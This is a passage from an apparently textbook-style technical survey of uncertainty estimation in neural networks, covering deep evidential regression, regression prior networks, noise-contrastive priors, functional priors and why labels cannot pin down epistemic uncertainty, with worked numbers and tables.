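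σ² ~ InverseGamma(α, β)

μ ~ Normal(γ, σ²/ν)

The first draw gives the variance of a bell curve and the second gives its centre. The predicted value is γ, and β sets the scale of the variance. The other two parameters behave like counts, as if the mean had been estimated from ν observations and the variance from 2α.

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, read the two kinds of uncertainty from these parameters:

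data uncertainty = E[σ²] = β / (α − 1)

epistemic uncertainty = Var[μ] = β / (ν(α − 1))

Both formulas need α above one. The second is the first divided by ν, just as the variance of an average falls with the number of measurements.

Suppose a network outputs γ = 2 metres, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 0.08 for one pixel. The data uncertainty is 0.08/2 = 0.04, which is a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.04/4 = 0.01, a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The total variance is 0.05.

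Averaging over all the bell curves gives a single prediction, a Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails. Its centre is γ, it has 2α degrees of freedom (fewer means heavier tails), and its squared scale is β(1 + 1/ν)/α.

When a network predicts several numbers at once, their errors may be correlated, so a covariance matrix replaces the variance. *Regression Prior Networks* (Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues, 2020) uses the Normal-Wishart, a distribution over the mean and the inverse of this matrix. *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert and Lavin, 2021) uses the normal-inverse-Wishart, a distribution over the mean and the matrix itself. With one target, both are equivalent to the NIG.

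### Training with an outlier set

Malinin and colleagues extended the reverse-KL loss of prior networks to regression. Each training example again needs a target distribution, which they build by starting from a weak prior with the mean and spread of all the training labels, then applying Bayes' rule as if they had observed the example's label n times. For outliers n is zero, so the target is the prior itself. The prior can't be completely flat, as it is in classification, because no proper distribution spreads evenly over all numbers.

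As with classification, the designer largely determines the amount of evidence. In a test on artificial data, the prior had a ν of 0.01 and n was 100. The target for a familiar input therefore had a ν of about 100, so its epistemic uncertainty was one-hundredth of its data uncertainty. For an outlier, the epistemic uncertainty was 100 times the data uncertainty.

The data in this test followed a wavy curve for inputs between −10 and 10, with the most noise near zero. The outliers had inputs between −25 and −20 or between 20 and 25. The trained network's data uncertainty was high where the noise was high, and its epistemic uncertainty was low within the training range and high outside it.

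### Penalising evidence for wrong predictions

Deep evidential regression, the method of Amini and colleagues, uses no outliers. The main part of its loss is the negative logarithm of the Student-t density at the correct label y. On its own, this gives overconfident networks, so they add a penalty on evidence that grows with the error:

λ |y − γ| (2ν + α)

The evidential classifier's penalty, a KL divergence from a distribution with no evidence, cannot be used here because that divergence is undefined for the NIG. Using a very small amount of evidence instead of zero made the results too sensitive to the amount chosen.

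A small network was trained on noisy values of y = x³ for x between −4 and 4. With λ = 0.01, its epistemic uncertainty grew outside this range. With smaller values of λ, the uncertainty shrank towards zero there, so the growth depended on the penalty.

On nine standard tabular datasets, the evidential network matched or beat dropout and an ensemble of five networks in likelihood on test data. It made predictions in about a quarter to a third of the ensemble's time. Amini and colleagues then trained a network to estimate depth from more than 27,000 photographs of rooms in the NYU Depth v2 dataset. Its calibration error was 0.033, compared with 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. Its uncertainty clearly rose on photographs of outdoor driving, by about as much as the other methods' did.

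They agreed in their reply to reviewers that nothing guarantees high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, and based their case on the experiments. A later paper, *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024), found that the network can also stop learning from training examples on which its uncertainty is high, much as the evidential classifiers stop learning from examples to which they assign zero evidence.

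### From rooms to roads and back

Malinin and colleagues compared both methods with an ensemble of five Gaussian networks on depth estimation, using NYU Depth v2 and KITTI, a dataset of road scenes. Each prior network trained on one dataset used the other as its outlier set. Accuracy was similar for all three methods. The table gives AUROCs, in percent, for detecting LSUN photographs of bedrooms. "Pairwise KL" is the average KL divergence between two bell curves drawn from the second-order distribution. Unlike a variance, it does not depend on the scale of the predicted depths.

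| Training data | Uncertainty score | Prior network | Evidential network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | Variance of the mean | 79.9 | 72.8 | 74.5 |
| Rooms | Pairwise KL | 19.9 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Roads | Variance of the mean | 100.0 | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| Roads | Pairwise KL | 100.0 | 0.5 | 82.2 |

The evidential network trained on roads almost always ranked bedroom images as more familiar than road images. Objects in the bedroom images are much closer to the camera, so the networks predicted small depths with small variances. Pairwise KL fixed this problem for the ensemble but not for the evidential network. Malinin and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence penalty, which depends on the absolute error. That error is usually smaller for nearby objects, so the network learns to assign them more evidence.

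The evidential network detected KITTI's road scenes well when trained on rooms, with an AUROC of 93.7% using the variance of the mean, but when trained on roads, it detected NYU's rooms with an AUROC of only 4.7%. The original paper's driving test also trained on rooms and tested on outdoor scenes, so it could not have revealed this weakness.

The prior network had the opposite pattern. When trained on roads, it detected unfamiliar images perfectly, but the outlier set contributed little, since a network with zero weight on the outliers already had an AUROC of 99.4% in a separate test of the loss. When trained on rooms, the prior network assigned more evidence to bedrooms than to familiar images, which is why its pairwise KL had an AUROC of only 19.9%. For photographs of churches, the AUROC of the pairwise KL fell to 0.3%, while that of the variance of the mean reached 99.2%. The variance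 could detect the churches only because the network also predicted much more noise for them.

Increasing the outlier weight improved detection on rooms but made the depth estimates less accurate. As the weight went from 0 to 0.05, the AUROC of total entropy rose from 69.1% to 87.6%, while the share of pixels with predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth fell from 85.2% to 55.6%. Further training recovered most of the accuracy. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the two tasks interfere because depth depends on local details, while telling datasets apart requires looking at the whole image.

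### Why the data cannot fix the split

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, raised a more basic objection to the evidential version. Its likelihood depends on the four parameters only through the Student-t distribution, and β and ν affect that distribution only through the combination

c = β(1 + 1/ν)

The Student-t has centre γ, 2α degrees of freedom and squared scale c/α. The data can therefore determine γ, α and c, but not β and ν separately. For any positive ν, setting

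β = cν / (1 + ν)

gives exactly the same prediction. The total variance, c/(α − 1), is the same for all these settings, but the ratio of epistemic to data uncertainty is 1/ν, which can be any positive number.

In the earlier example, α = 3 and c = 0.08 × 1.25 = 0.1. The table shows four settings with these values of α and c. The last two columns give the two parts of the loss when the prediction is 2 metres, the correct depth is 2.3 metres and λ = 0.01.

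| ν | β | Data uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty | Student-t loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.099 | 0.0495 | 0.0005 | 0.56 | 0.603 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 | 0.56 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 | 0.56 | 0.015 |
| 0.25 | 0.020 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 | 0.56 | 0.011 |

In the first row, almost all the uncertainty is noise that more data would not remove. In the last row, 80% of it comes from lack of knowledge. A different label would change the Student-t loss by the same amount in every row, so even unlimited data would not help choose between the rows.

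The penalty does differ between the rows, but it is always lowest for the smallest ν. If training minimised the loss completely, ν would go to zero and all the uncertainty would count as epistemic, regardless of how noisy the data were or how many examples there were.

In practice, training stops before this happens. Meinert and colleagues repeated the x³ experiment 50 times to see what determines ν. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the current error, so ν falls furthest where the network is slow to fit the data. This effect weakens as the fit improves, so the errors in the first few epochs largely determine the final value. The epistemic uncertainty therefore mainly reflects how quickly the network learned each part of the curve. This may be why it rises outside the training range in this experiment. The values of x³ are largest in magnitude at the two ends, so a new network's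 errors are probably largest there too, and the low ν could carry over to the region beyond.

The network's estimate of data uncertainty peaked at about 0.7, although the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. The scale of the Student-t, which the data do determine, was close to 3. Meinert and colleagues therefore proposed using this scale as the data uncertainty and 1/√ν as a relative measure of epistemic uncertainty.

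This did not solve the problem on real images. In the depth task, 1/√ν was less useful than the original epistemic uncertainty, which was almost the same as the scale of the Student-t. An ordinary Gaussian network, which has no second-order distribution, also predicted larger standard deviations on the outdoor images. With longer training, it separated outdoor images from images of rooms better but became less well calibrated. The original network's success at detecting outdoor scenes is therefore weak evidence that it had learned to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

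Meinert and colleagues still defend the method as a heuristic. If high scores only flag predictions for a person to check, their exact values matter less than how they rank the inputs, and a method that needs no outliers is valuable. The defence is reasonable if users can test the ranking on the kinds of unfamiliar input they expect. The result on road scenes shows that the ranking is not always reliable.

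### Adding the missing information

The problem remains in recent work. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle physics paper, notes that the likelihood alone does not determine the four outputs, and *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) adds that the split is sensitive to the choice of loss. The method is still in use, for example in *EviDep* (2026), which estimates depression from several kinds of data and outputs the same four NIG parameters.

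The regression prior network avoids the ambiguity because its loss compares the whole second-order distribution with a target whose ν is set by the designer. *Theoretical Study on the Evidential Learning-based Variational Autoencoder* (Wang, 2026) analyses a similar solution for a network that compresses its input into a few hidden variables. Adding a KL divergence from a fixed NIG prior always selects exactly one split, but the split depends on the prior. For example, when the network's Student-t is the same as the prior's, the selected ν is 4 if the prior is the second row of the table above and 1 if it is the third row, although both priors make the same prediction. Changing the prior can even change which of two inputs has the higher ratio of epistemic to data uncertainty.

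*ELECTRIC* (2026), a paper on reconstructing CT scans, suggests having the network predict the size, mean and spread of an imaginary dataset, and then calculating the NIG parameters with Bayes' rule. In the standard version of this rule, the dataset's size determines both ν and α, which removes the free parameter. The split then depends on α, which sets how heavy the tails of the Student-t are. This is a fragile basis, because in the x³ experiment the networks learned an α of about 2 even though the noise was Gaussian, which corresponds to an infinite α.

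Another option is to measure the data uncertainty separately. Wang (2026), in *PEEL*, does this for simulated CT scans, where the physics of the noise is known. The method first trains a network with only the Student-t loss, to predict γ, α and c, and then freezes it. Next, it simulates 32 noisy scans of each training object and measures how much the network's reconstruction varies between them. An extra output learns to predict this variance, u, from a single scan. If V is the total variance, the remaining parameters are

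β = (α − 1)u and ν = u / (V − u)

In the running example, V is 0.05. If the simulations gave u = 0.03, β would be 0.06 and ν would be 1.5, which leaves an epistemic uncertainty of 0.02.

On 30 new simulated objects at five radiation doses, the predicted data uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.95 with the variance across 400 simulated scans. About 99% of pixels had a valid solution, with u between zero and V. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and Wang did not test unfamiliar inputs or the accuracy of the epistemic part. A conceptual weakness is that u measures how much the reconstruction changes with the noise, so a network that ignored its input would have zero data uncertainty, and all of its error would count as epistemic.

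Checking the epistemic part requires data for which the correct uncertainty is known. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built 13 such datasets by combining real inputs with artificial targets. They drew the function behind the targets from a known distribution, so they could calculate how uncertain a learner should be after seeing the training data. Of the 17 methods they tested, two based on Gaussian processes came closest to the correct values. Most methods tracked the spread of the plausible functions but missed the systematic error in their predictions.

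## Noise-contrastive priors

A noise-contrastive prior (NCP) is a training term that rewards a network for being uncertain on slightly altered copies of its training inputs, so it doesn't require an outlier set from another source. *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (Hafner, Tran and colleagues, 2018; published at UAI 2019) proposed it for regression. In the paper's main version, the network outputs a noise level and a distribution over the predicted mean, which together give a second-order distribution over normal distributions. The distribution over the mean comes from treating some of the network's weights as uncertain, and NCPs address a weakness in the usual way of doing this.

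### The trouble with priors on weights

A Bayesian neural network needs a prior distribution over its weights, usually an independent Gaussian for each one. This is convenient, but nobody has beliefs about individual weights, and it is hard to tell what a prior on weights implies about the network's outputs.

For example, suppose a ReLU unit has no bias, an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. Changing the weights to 10 and 0.1 leaves the function the same, but the log-density of the weights under a standard Gaussian prior falls by 49. The standard deviation of the network's output also depends on the network's size. If 200 hidden units each output 1 and their outgoing weights have a standard deviation of 1, the output has a standard deviation of about 14. With 1,000 units and the same prior on each weight, it is about 32.

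Training narrows the distribution over weights to those that fit the data, but many of these weights give different predictions on other inputs, and the prior barely favours one over another. Hafner and colleagues also point out that variational inference usually penalises each weight separately for moving away from its prior, so many weights can stay at the prior and contribute nothing to the fit.

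A more informative prior on weights can improve out-of-distribution detection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained a Bayesian network on only 500 MNIST digits, with a prior they had tuned. Using the entropy of its predictions to detect Fashion-MNIST clothing gave an AUROC of 83.1%, compared with 52.4% for an ordinary network. The Bayesian network also classified digits more accurately (92.6% against 84.2%), which may explain part of the gain in detection.

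The CIFAR-10 experiment used 5,000 images and a prior centred on the weights of a network pretrained on ImageNet. Using entropy to detect house numbers gave an AUROC of 91.1%, barely above the 90.8% of an ordinary network that started from the same weights. Mutual information, which should isolate epistemic uncertainty, had an AUROC of 79.0% on house numbers and only 56.4% on textures.

### Noise on the inputs, width on the outputs

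Hafner and colleagues state the prior in terms of inputs and outputs instead. The input prior describes where the network should be uncertain, and the output prior describes how uncertain it should be there. Ideally the input prior would cover everything outside the training distribution, but no uniform distribution exists over an unbounded space. They therefore use points that are easy to generate and close to the training data.

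Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of examples (x, y) and compute the usual loss, −ln p(y | x).
2. Add random noise to each input, x̃ = x + ε, where ε comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σₓ². For an input that is a category, change it to another category with some probability.
3. Run the network on x̃ and compare its output with a wide Gaussian centred on the original label, Normal(y, σᵧ²).
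4. Update the network to reduce the sum of the two losses.

The full loss is

L = average of −ln p(y | x) + γ × average of KL[Normal(y, σᵧ²) ‖ output at x̃]

where γ sets how much the prior counts. Keeping the true label as the centre resembles data augmentation, in which a network learns to give the right answer for slightly altered inputs. If a flight's recorded details change a little, its expected delay should stay about the same, but the network should be less certain of it. A centre of zero would instead pull predictions towards zero around every training example.

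When the target and the output have the same centre, a target standard deviation s and a predicted one v, the penalty is

KL[target ‖ output] = ln(v/s) + s²/(2v²) − ½

Suppose the target standard deviation is 1 and the network predicts 0.1. The penalty, KL[target ‖ output], is −2.3 + 50 − 0.5 = 47.2 nats. The reverse divergence, KL[output ‖ target], is 2.3 + 0.005 − 0.5 = 1.8 nats. The table gives both divergences for other predictions.

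| Predicted standard deviation | KL[target ‖ output], used in NCPs | KL[output ‖ target] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 47.2 |

The direction of the KL divergence in the loss penalizes an output that is ten times too narrow far more than one that is ten times too wide, which suits a method for preventing overconfidence. However, Hafner and colleagues' derivation of the loss from variational inference gives the opposite direction. The derivation is also only approximate, because it replaces a KL divergence between distributions over weights with one between distributions over outputs, and the two are equal only if different weights always give different functions. They kept the direction in the loss because it follows from maximum likelihood with augmented data, and they found no significant difference between the two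 directions in preliminary experiments.

The two directions should still give different results where labels conflict, as they did for prior networks. Suppose noisy copies of two training examples, with labels of −3 and 3, land on the same input, and the target standard deviation is 1. In the direction NCPs use, the divergence is lowest for a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the combined targets, so the best output has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10, or a standard deviation of about 3.2. The opposite direction gives a standard deviation of 1 regardless of the labels. Label noise can therefore raise the network's estimate of epistemic uncertainty in the direction NCPs use.

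### A Bayesian last layer or an explicit switch

In the main version, only the last-layer weights that produce the mean have a distribution. The earlier layers turn the input into features h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on, and each last-layer weight wⱼ is Gaussian with mean mⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ. The predicted mean is then also Gaussian:

μ(x) ~ Normal(Σⱼ mⱼ hⱼ(x), Σⱼ sⱼ² hⱼ(x)²)

The variance of the distribution of the predicted mean μ(x) is the epistemic uncertainty. A separate output σ²(x) estimates the noise in the labels, which is the data uncertainty. The NCP term applies only to the distribution of μ(x) and replaces the usual penalty on the weights. The term has an exact formula, so computing it requires no extra sampling. Hafner and colleagues argue that the term also makes collapse to the prior unlikely, because an output that matched the wide prior everywhere would fit the training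 labels badly.

The term does have a side effect on familiar inputs. Where training examples are dense, noisy copies land among real examples, and the two parts of the loss pull in opposite directions at the same inputs. If the label noise has a standard deviation of n and γ is 1, the part of the loss that depends on the epistemic standard deviation v is

v²/(2n²) + ln v + s²/(2v²)

With n = 0.1 and s = 1, this is lowest at v = 0.31. More data would not reduce v, because both parts of the loss are averages over the training set. A true Bayesian posterior would keep narrowing as data was added. The network can still give this input a lower v than an unfamiliar one, whose v would be near 1, but the size of v depends on the designer's choice of s and γ, much as a prior network's precision depends on β.

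The second version has no distribution over weights. It adds an output π(x), the probability that the input is OOD, which acts as a switch between two predictions:

p(y | x) = (1 − π(x)) Normal(μ(x), σ²(x)) + π(x) Normal(μᵧ, σᵧ²)

The first Gaussian is the network's ordinary prediction and the second is a fixed wide one. Training treats every original input as familiar and every noisy copy as OOD:

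L = −ln Normal(y; μ(x), σ²(x)) − ln(1 − π(x)) − ln π(x̃)

The last two terms train a binary classifier to tell clean inputs from noisy ones. Where clean and noisy inputs are equally common, the best π is one half.

### Two bands of data

Hafner and colleagues first tested NCPs on a sine curve with a slight slope and label noise that increases with x. Labels were available only in two bands of x, and the networks were tested on all points without a visible label, including those outside the bands. Each network started with ten labels and picked another every 1,000 epochs.

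This is active learning, in which the network's own uncertainty determines which examples to label next. The best candidates have high epistemic uncertainty and little label noise, because one noisy label reveals little about the curve. The Bayesian networks chose each candidate with a probability proportional to

(1 + epistemic variance / noise variance)²

If two candidates both have an epistemic variance of 1 and their noise variances are 1 and 0.1, their weights are 4 and 121. The second is about 30 times as likely to be chosen next.

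Over 20 runs, the test error of the networks with NCPs fell as they acquired labels. An ordinary network and a Bayesian network with a Gaussian prior on its weights both overfitted early and chose less informative points. The Bayesian network still did better than the ordinary one. In a related test with five runs, the Bayesian network's root mean squared error (RMSE) was 0.75 and the ordinary network's was 1.46, but both varied widely between runs. After training, the networks with NCPs were uncertain between and beyond the two bands, whereas the other two were overconfident there.

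The noisy inputs lie close to the data, so the network isn't directly trained to give wide outputs farther away. Hafner and colleagues assume that, in practice, teaching uncertainty near the edge of the training distribution is enough to make the network uncertain everywhere outside it. They cite their own plots and a two-dimensional test by Lee and colleagues, who had made the same suggestion. But their own plots have only one input dimension, where two bands of data have just four edges and random noise easily covers all of them.

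Results with classifiers count against the hypothesis. The classifiers that Vernekar and colleagues trained became confident again beyond the outliers. This also happened with other network sizes and numbers of input dimensions, and with sigmoid units in place of ReLUs, although fewer distant points then had high confidence. When Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain on house numbers, its AUROC for detecting pure Gaussian noise rose only from 10.2% to 14.1%, so it was still usually more confident on noise than on CIFAR-10 photographs.

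The regression network with a Bayesian last layer has an advantage over these classifiers. Far from the data, the features of a ReLU-type network change at a constant rate, so the standard deviation of μ(x) eventually grows in proportion to distance, unless all the features with uncertain weights stop changing. Training the network to give a wide output near the boundary sets a high starting level, and the network's form widens the output further at great distances. This would explain why the hypothesis worked in the plots, but the explanation relies on the Bayesian last layer and doesn't cover gaps between groups of training examples.

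The OOD switch lacks this advantage. Like the "reject" class that Vernekar and colleagues recommended, it works far from the data only if its logit keeps rising there. If the logit falls, π approaches 0 and the network becomes confident again.

### Choosing which flights to label

The larger test was to predict flight delays in minutes from eight inputs describing each flight. The training set had 700,000 flights and the test set had 100,000 later ones, so the test data differed slightly from the training data. The networks started with ten labels and selected ten more every 50 epochs.

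The Bayesian network had a similar average log-likelihood with and without the NCP on the flights whose labels it had seen, but a much better one with the NCP on the test flights. The test log-likelihood of the networks without NCPs got worse during the run as they overfitted the few labels they had. The Bayesian network with the NCP also had the lowest RMSE. The NCP therefore helped most when there were few labels, because overfitting does the most harm then.

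To test how much the size of the input noise matters, Hafner and colleagues repeated the flight test with variances from 0.1 to 1.0, using both Gaussian and uniform noise. The NCP lowered the Bayesian network's RMSE at every variance and gave the best log-likelihood of the methods at every variance below 0.6. For the network with an OOD switch, less noise improved the log-likelihood but made the RMSE worse. This makes sense, because less noise puts more of the supposedly OOD copies among familiar flights. On the sine curve, the Bayesian network needed a variance of at least 0.3 to do well consistently.

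In these tests, the noise needed little tuning with one or eight inputs, but this may not hold for thousands of inputs, where the direction of the noise matters as well as its size.

With all 700,000 labels, the NCP brought no gain. The Bayesian network's RMSE was 24.71 minutes with the NCP and 24.59 without it, and the network with the switch had an RMSE of 24.68. All three had the same average log-likelihood. Even without the NCP, the Bayesian network beat the best earlier result in the comparison, 26.57 minutes, so the improvement must have come from something else, such as the larger network. Hafner and colleagues present this run as a test of scale and note that uncertainty estimates are unnecessary when there is plenty of training data similar to the test data.

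### Noisy pixels and unfamiliar photographs

Hafner and colleagues left image classification to future work and suggested using correlated noise for it, such as mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Independent noise on each pixel produces speckle, which is a poor substitute for a photograph of a new kind of object because such a photograph still has edges, shapes and smooth surfaces.

Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values moves the image a distance of about 0.1 × √3072 = 5.5. If real photographs differ from one another mainly along 30 directions in this space, the noise moves the image only about 0.1 × √30 = 0.55 along those directions, which is 1% of the squared distance. Nearly all of the change is speckle that photographs don't have, and a network can learn to be uncertain by detecting that speckle alone. Lee and colleagues likewise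 found realistic images more useful than Gaussian noise as training outliers for image classifiers.

Ran, Xu and colleagues (2020) applied noise-contrastive priors (NCPs) to images in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Samples via Variational Auto-encoder with Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder compresses an image into a distribution over a few hidden variables, and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. The model also estimates how likely an image is, but these estimates are often higher for unfamiliar images than for images like those it was trained on. When the model was trained on CIFAR-10, using its likelihood to detect images of house numbers gave an AUROC of only 5.7%. For a model trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST digits, the AUROC was 3.5%.

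They added Gaussian noise to the training images and trained the encoder to give the noisy copies a wide distribution over the hidden variables. They used the opposite KL direction, KL[output ‖ target], to match the rest of the autoencoder's loss. Their detector measures how far an image's hidden distribution is from the wide target, relative to the largest such distance among the noisy training images. The detector's AUROC was 100% on both tests.

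It is less clear that training with noise made the encoder uncertain on unfamiliar images. If it had, house numbers should be close to the wide target, and the paper's decision rule does flag images at a small distance from it. But Ran and colleagues report that the unfamiliar images had larger distances than the familiar ones. They also got an AUROC of 100% after swapping the targets for clean and noisy training images, so that the clean ones had the wide target. The score evidently separates the datasets, but perhaps because of some other difference between them. Both tests also compare very different kinds of image, and Ran and colleagues concede that Gaussian noise cannot capture what OOD data look like in real applications.

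### Stand-ins for fusion simulators

NCPs are used more in physics, where problems often have at most a few dozen inputs and each label requires a slow simulation. *EuroPED-NN* (Panera Alvarez, Ho et al., 2024) trained a network to imitate a simulator of the plasma edge in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device. The paper extended the method to several outputs and added a similar KL term for the data uncertainty on noisy inputs. The network's predictions matched those of an ordinary network, and its uncertainty highlighted regions outside the training data.

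In *Efficient dataset construction using active learning and uncertainty-aware neural networks*, Ho, Zanisi and colleagues (2025) used active learning to imitate a plasma turbulence simulator with 16 inputs. They first tried an evidential regression network, but its uncertainty did not identify gaps in the training set. They then used NCP networks to choose new simulations over 45 rounds, which expanded the training set from 100 points to about 10,000. The final networks explained about 75% of the variance in the test data and did better than networks trained on the same number of randomly chosen points. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the NCP, because they did not repeat the procedure without the NCP term.

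The KL term often made training fail. A sudden, very large gradient would push the network into a state with huge uncertainties, from which it usually did not recover. Ho and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the Fisher–Rao distance, another measure of how far apart two Gaussians are. When the centres are equal, it is

√2 × |ln(v/s)|

so it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two standard deviations. Their settings list an epistemic prior of 0.001, apparently the target standard deviation. If the network outputs a standard deviation of 1, the KL divergence in the direction they give, KL[output ‖ target], is about 500,000, while the Fisher–Rao distance is 9.8. The change made failures much rarer but did not eliminate them.

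A target of 0.001 is also surprisingly narrow for a method based on wide outputs. Unless the simulator's outputs are on a very small scale, the term would reward near-certainty on the noisy inputs. The useful uncertainty in the gaps might then come mostly from the Bayesian last layer, though Ho and colleagues do not test this. They warn that the networks systematically underpredict large values, and suggest that if these problems persist, the NCP networks could be used for an initial dataset and then replaced with ensembles.

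### Priors on whole functions

An NCP constrains the output at one noisy input at a time, so it cannot express how the outputs at different inputs should be related. For example, two distributions over functions can have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 at every input, even if one contains only flat lines at random heights and the other draws the value at each input independently. The NCP penalty is the same for both.

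A Gaussian process describes these relationships. It is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and a kernel specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. A common kernel for inputs a distance d apart is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the function can vary. If the prior standard deviation is 1 and there is one exact observation, the standard deviation at distance d from it is

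√(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

This is 0 at the observation, 0.47 at half a length scale, 0.80 at one length scale and 0.99 at two. Uncertainty returns to the prior level in every direction without training on outliers, so this approach does not rely on the boundary hypothesis. The designer still has to choose a measure of distance, and differences between pixel values are a poor measure of how unfamiliar a photograph is.

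Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, use a Gaussian process as the prior for a neural network. Training maximises

Σ E[ln p(y | f(x))] − KL[q(f) ‖ p(f)]

where q(f) is the network's distribution over functions and p(f) is the prior. The first term rewards fitting the labels and the second penalises departures from the prior. Because both distributions are over functions, changing the number of hidden units does not change what the prior means.

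Computing a KL divergence between distributions over functions is difficult because a function has values at infinitely many inputs. Sun and colleagues prove that this divergence equals the supremum, or least upper bound, of the KL divergences between the distributions of function values at finite sets of inputs. In practice, they compare the network with the prior at a finite "measurement set" of inputs and estimate the gradient of the divergence from sampled functions. They report that the method extrapolates well with several structured priors, gives reliable uncertainty estimates and scales to large datasets.

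The theorem also implies that a finite measurement set can only underestimate the full divergence, so the network may match the prior at the chosen inputs and depart from it elsewhere. When inputs have thousands of dimensions, no practical measurement set can cover the space, and the same is true of a set of training outliers.

Hafner and colleagues describe this approach as interesting but more complex than theirs. They suggest that priors on inputs and outputs could also express properties such as periodicity, and might offer a scalable alternative to Gaussian processes. Their experiments test only the simpler goal of wide outputs near the data. *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling* (2024) instead trains an ensemble for mechanics simulations, using a penalty that pulls each network's weights towards a different random starting point. It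 adds correlations between weights to that penalty to convey prior knowledge about the function.

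## What class labels can teach a network about its own ignorance

In most of the methods described so far, the designer chooses a number, such as β in a prior network or λ in belief matching, that sets how narrow the network's distribution is on familiar inputs. A series of theoretical papers since 2022 argues that training on labels cannot avoid this choice, because labels contain information about the class probabilities at an input but not about how uncertain the network should be of those probabilities.

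### One toss per coin

Suppose we draw coins from a large bag and toss each one once, and half land heads. All the coins may be fair, or half may have two heads and half two tails. We cannot tell which from single tosses, however many coins we draw, but we can if we toss each coin twice, because the two results always match for the trick coins and match only half the time for fair ones.

Most training sets resemble the single tosses, since each photograph usually has one label. More labels alone would not solve the problem, as Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) explain in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. Fitting a second-order distribution by ordinary statistics would require a sample of probability vectors drawn from it, but each input has only one fixed vector of true class probabilities. The coins in the bag really do differ, whereas the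 spread in a network's output is supposed to represent what the network has not learned about one coin. Bengs and colleagues conclude that a second-order distribution has to be learned by Bayesian methods, with a prior that influences how much uncertainty remains.

### Losses without a penalty

The simplest way to train a second-order distribution is to average an ordinary loss over it. Suppose ten tosses of one coin give seven heads, and the network outputs a beta distribution, which is a Dirichlet distribution over two classes. The table gives the average logarithmic loss over the ten tosses for several such distributions.

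| Output | Standard deviation of the probability of heads | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.289 | 1.0000 |
| Beta(7,3) | 0.138 | 0.6640 |
| Beta(70,30) | 0.046 | 0.6159 |
| Beta(700,300) | 0.014 | 0.6114 |
| All probability on 0.7 | 0 | 0.6109 |

The best output is a single point, which represents complete certainty after only ten tosses. The table would be identical for 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. By contrast, a Bayesian who started from the flat distribution would have Beta(8,4) after ten tosses, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

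The collapse happens because the logarithmic loss is convex. By Jensen's inequality, its average over a spread of predictions is at least as high as the loss of their mean, so spreading the distribution out around the same mean cannot lower the average loss. The squared-error loss is also convex and has the same problem.

Methods that average the predictions before computing the loss have a different defect. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) show in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that, for a Dirichlet, this loss depends only on the mean. Beta(7,3) and Beta(700,300) therefore give the same loss, and the starting values and the optimiser determine which one the network learns. The four-parameter regression networks have the same ambiguity.

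Networks that predict counts, such as the number of visitors in an hour, seem to avoid this problem. They output a gamma distribution over the average rate, and each gamma distribution predicts a different distribution of counts. The data can therefore determine its width, but a wide gamma distribution fits best when the counts vary more than they would at a fixed rate. Its width then measures extra variation in the data, like the variation between coins in the bag, and not necessarily the network's lack of knowledge.

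### No loss rewards an honest width

These examples don't rule out the possibility that a better loss would work. Suitable losses exist for ordinary predictions. A loss is a proper scoring rule if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest average loss, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher one. The logarithmic loss is strictly proper. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, reporting 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.611 and reporting 0.9 gives an average loss of 0.765.

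Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, extend this idea to second-order distributions. Suppose a learner's honest belief about the class probabilities is the distribution Q, but it reports R. If L(R, y) is the loss when the label turns out to be y, the learner's expected loss is

S(R, Q) = average of L(R, y), with p drawn from Q and then y drawn from p

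A strictly proper second-order rule would make S(R, Q) lowest only when R equals Q. No such rule exists, and a short argument shows why. Drawing p from Q and then y from p gives class k with probability mₖ, the mean of pₖ under Q. The expected loss is therefore

S(R, Q) = Σₖ mₖ L(R, k)

which depends on the belief Q only through its mean. A learner who knows nothing about a coin might believe Beta(1,1), and one who has tossed it many times might believe Beta(50,50). Both means are one half, so every possible report has the same expected loss for both learners. Whatever report is best for one is also best for the other, and no loss can reward each of them only for reporting its own belief.

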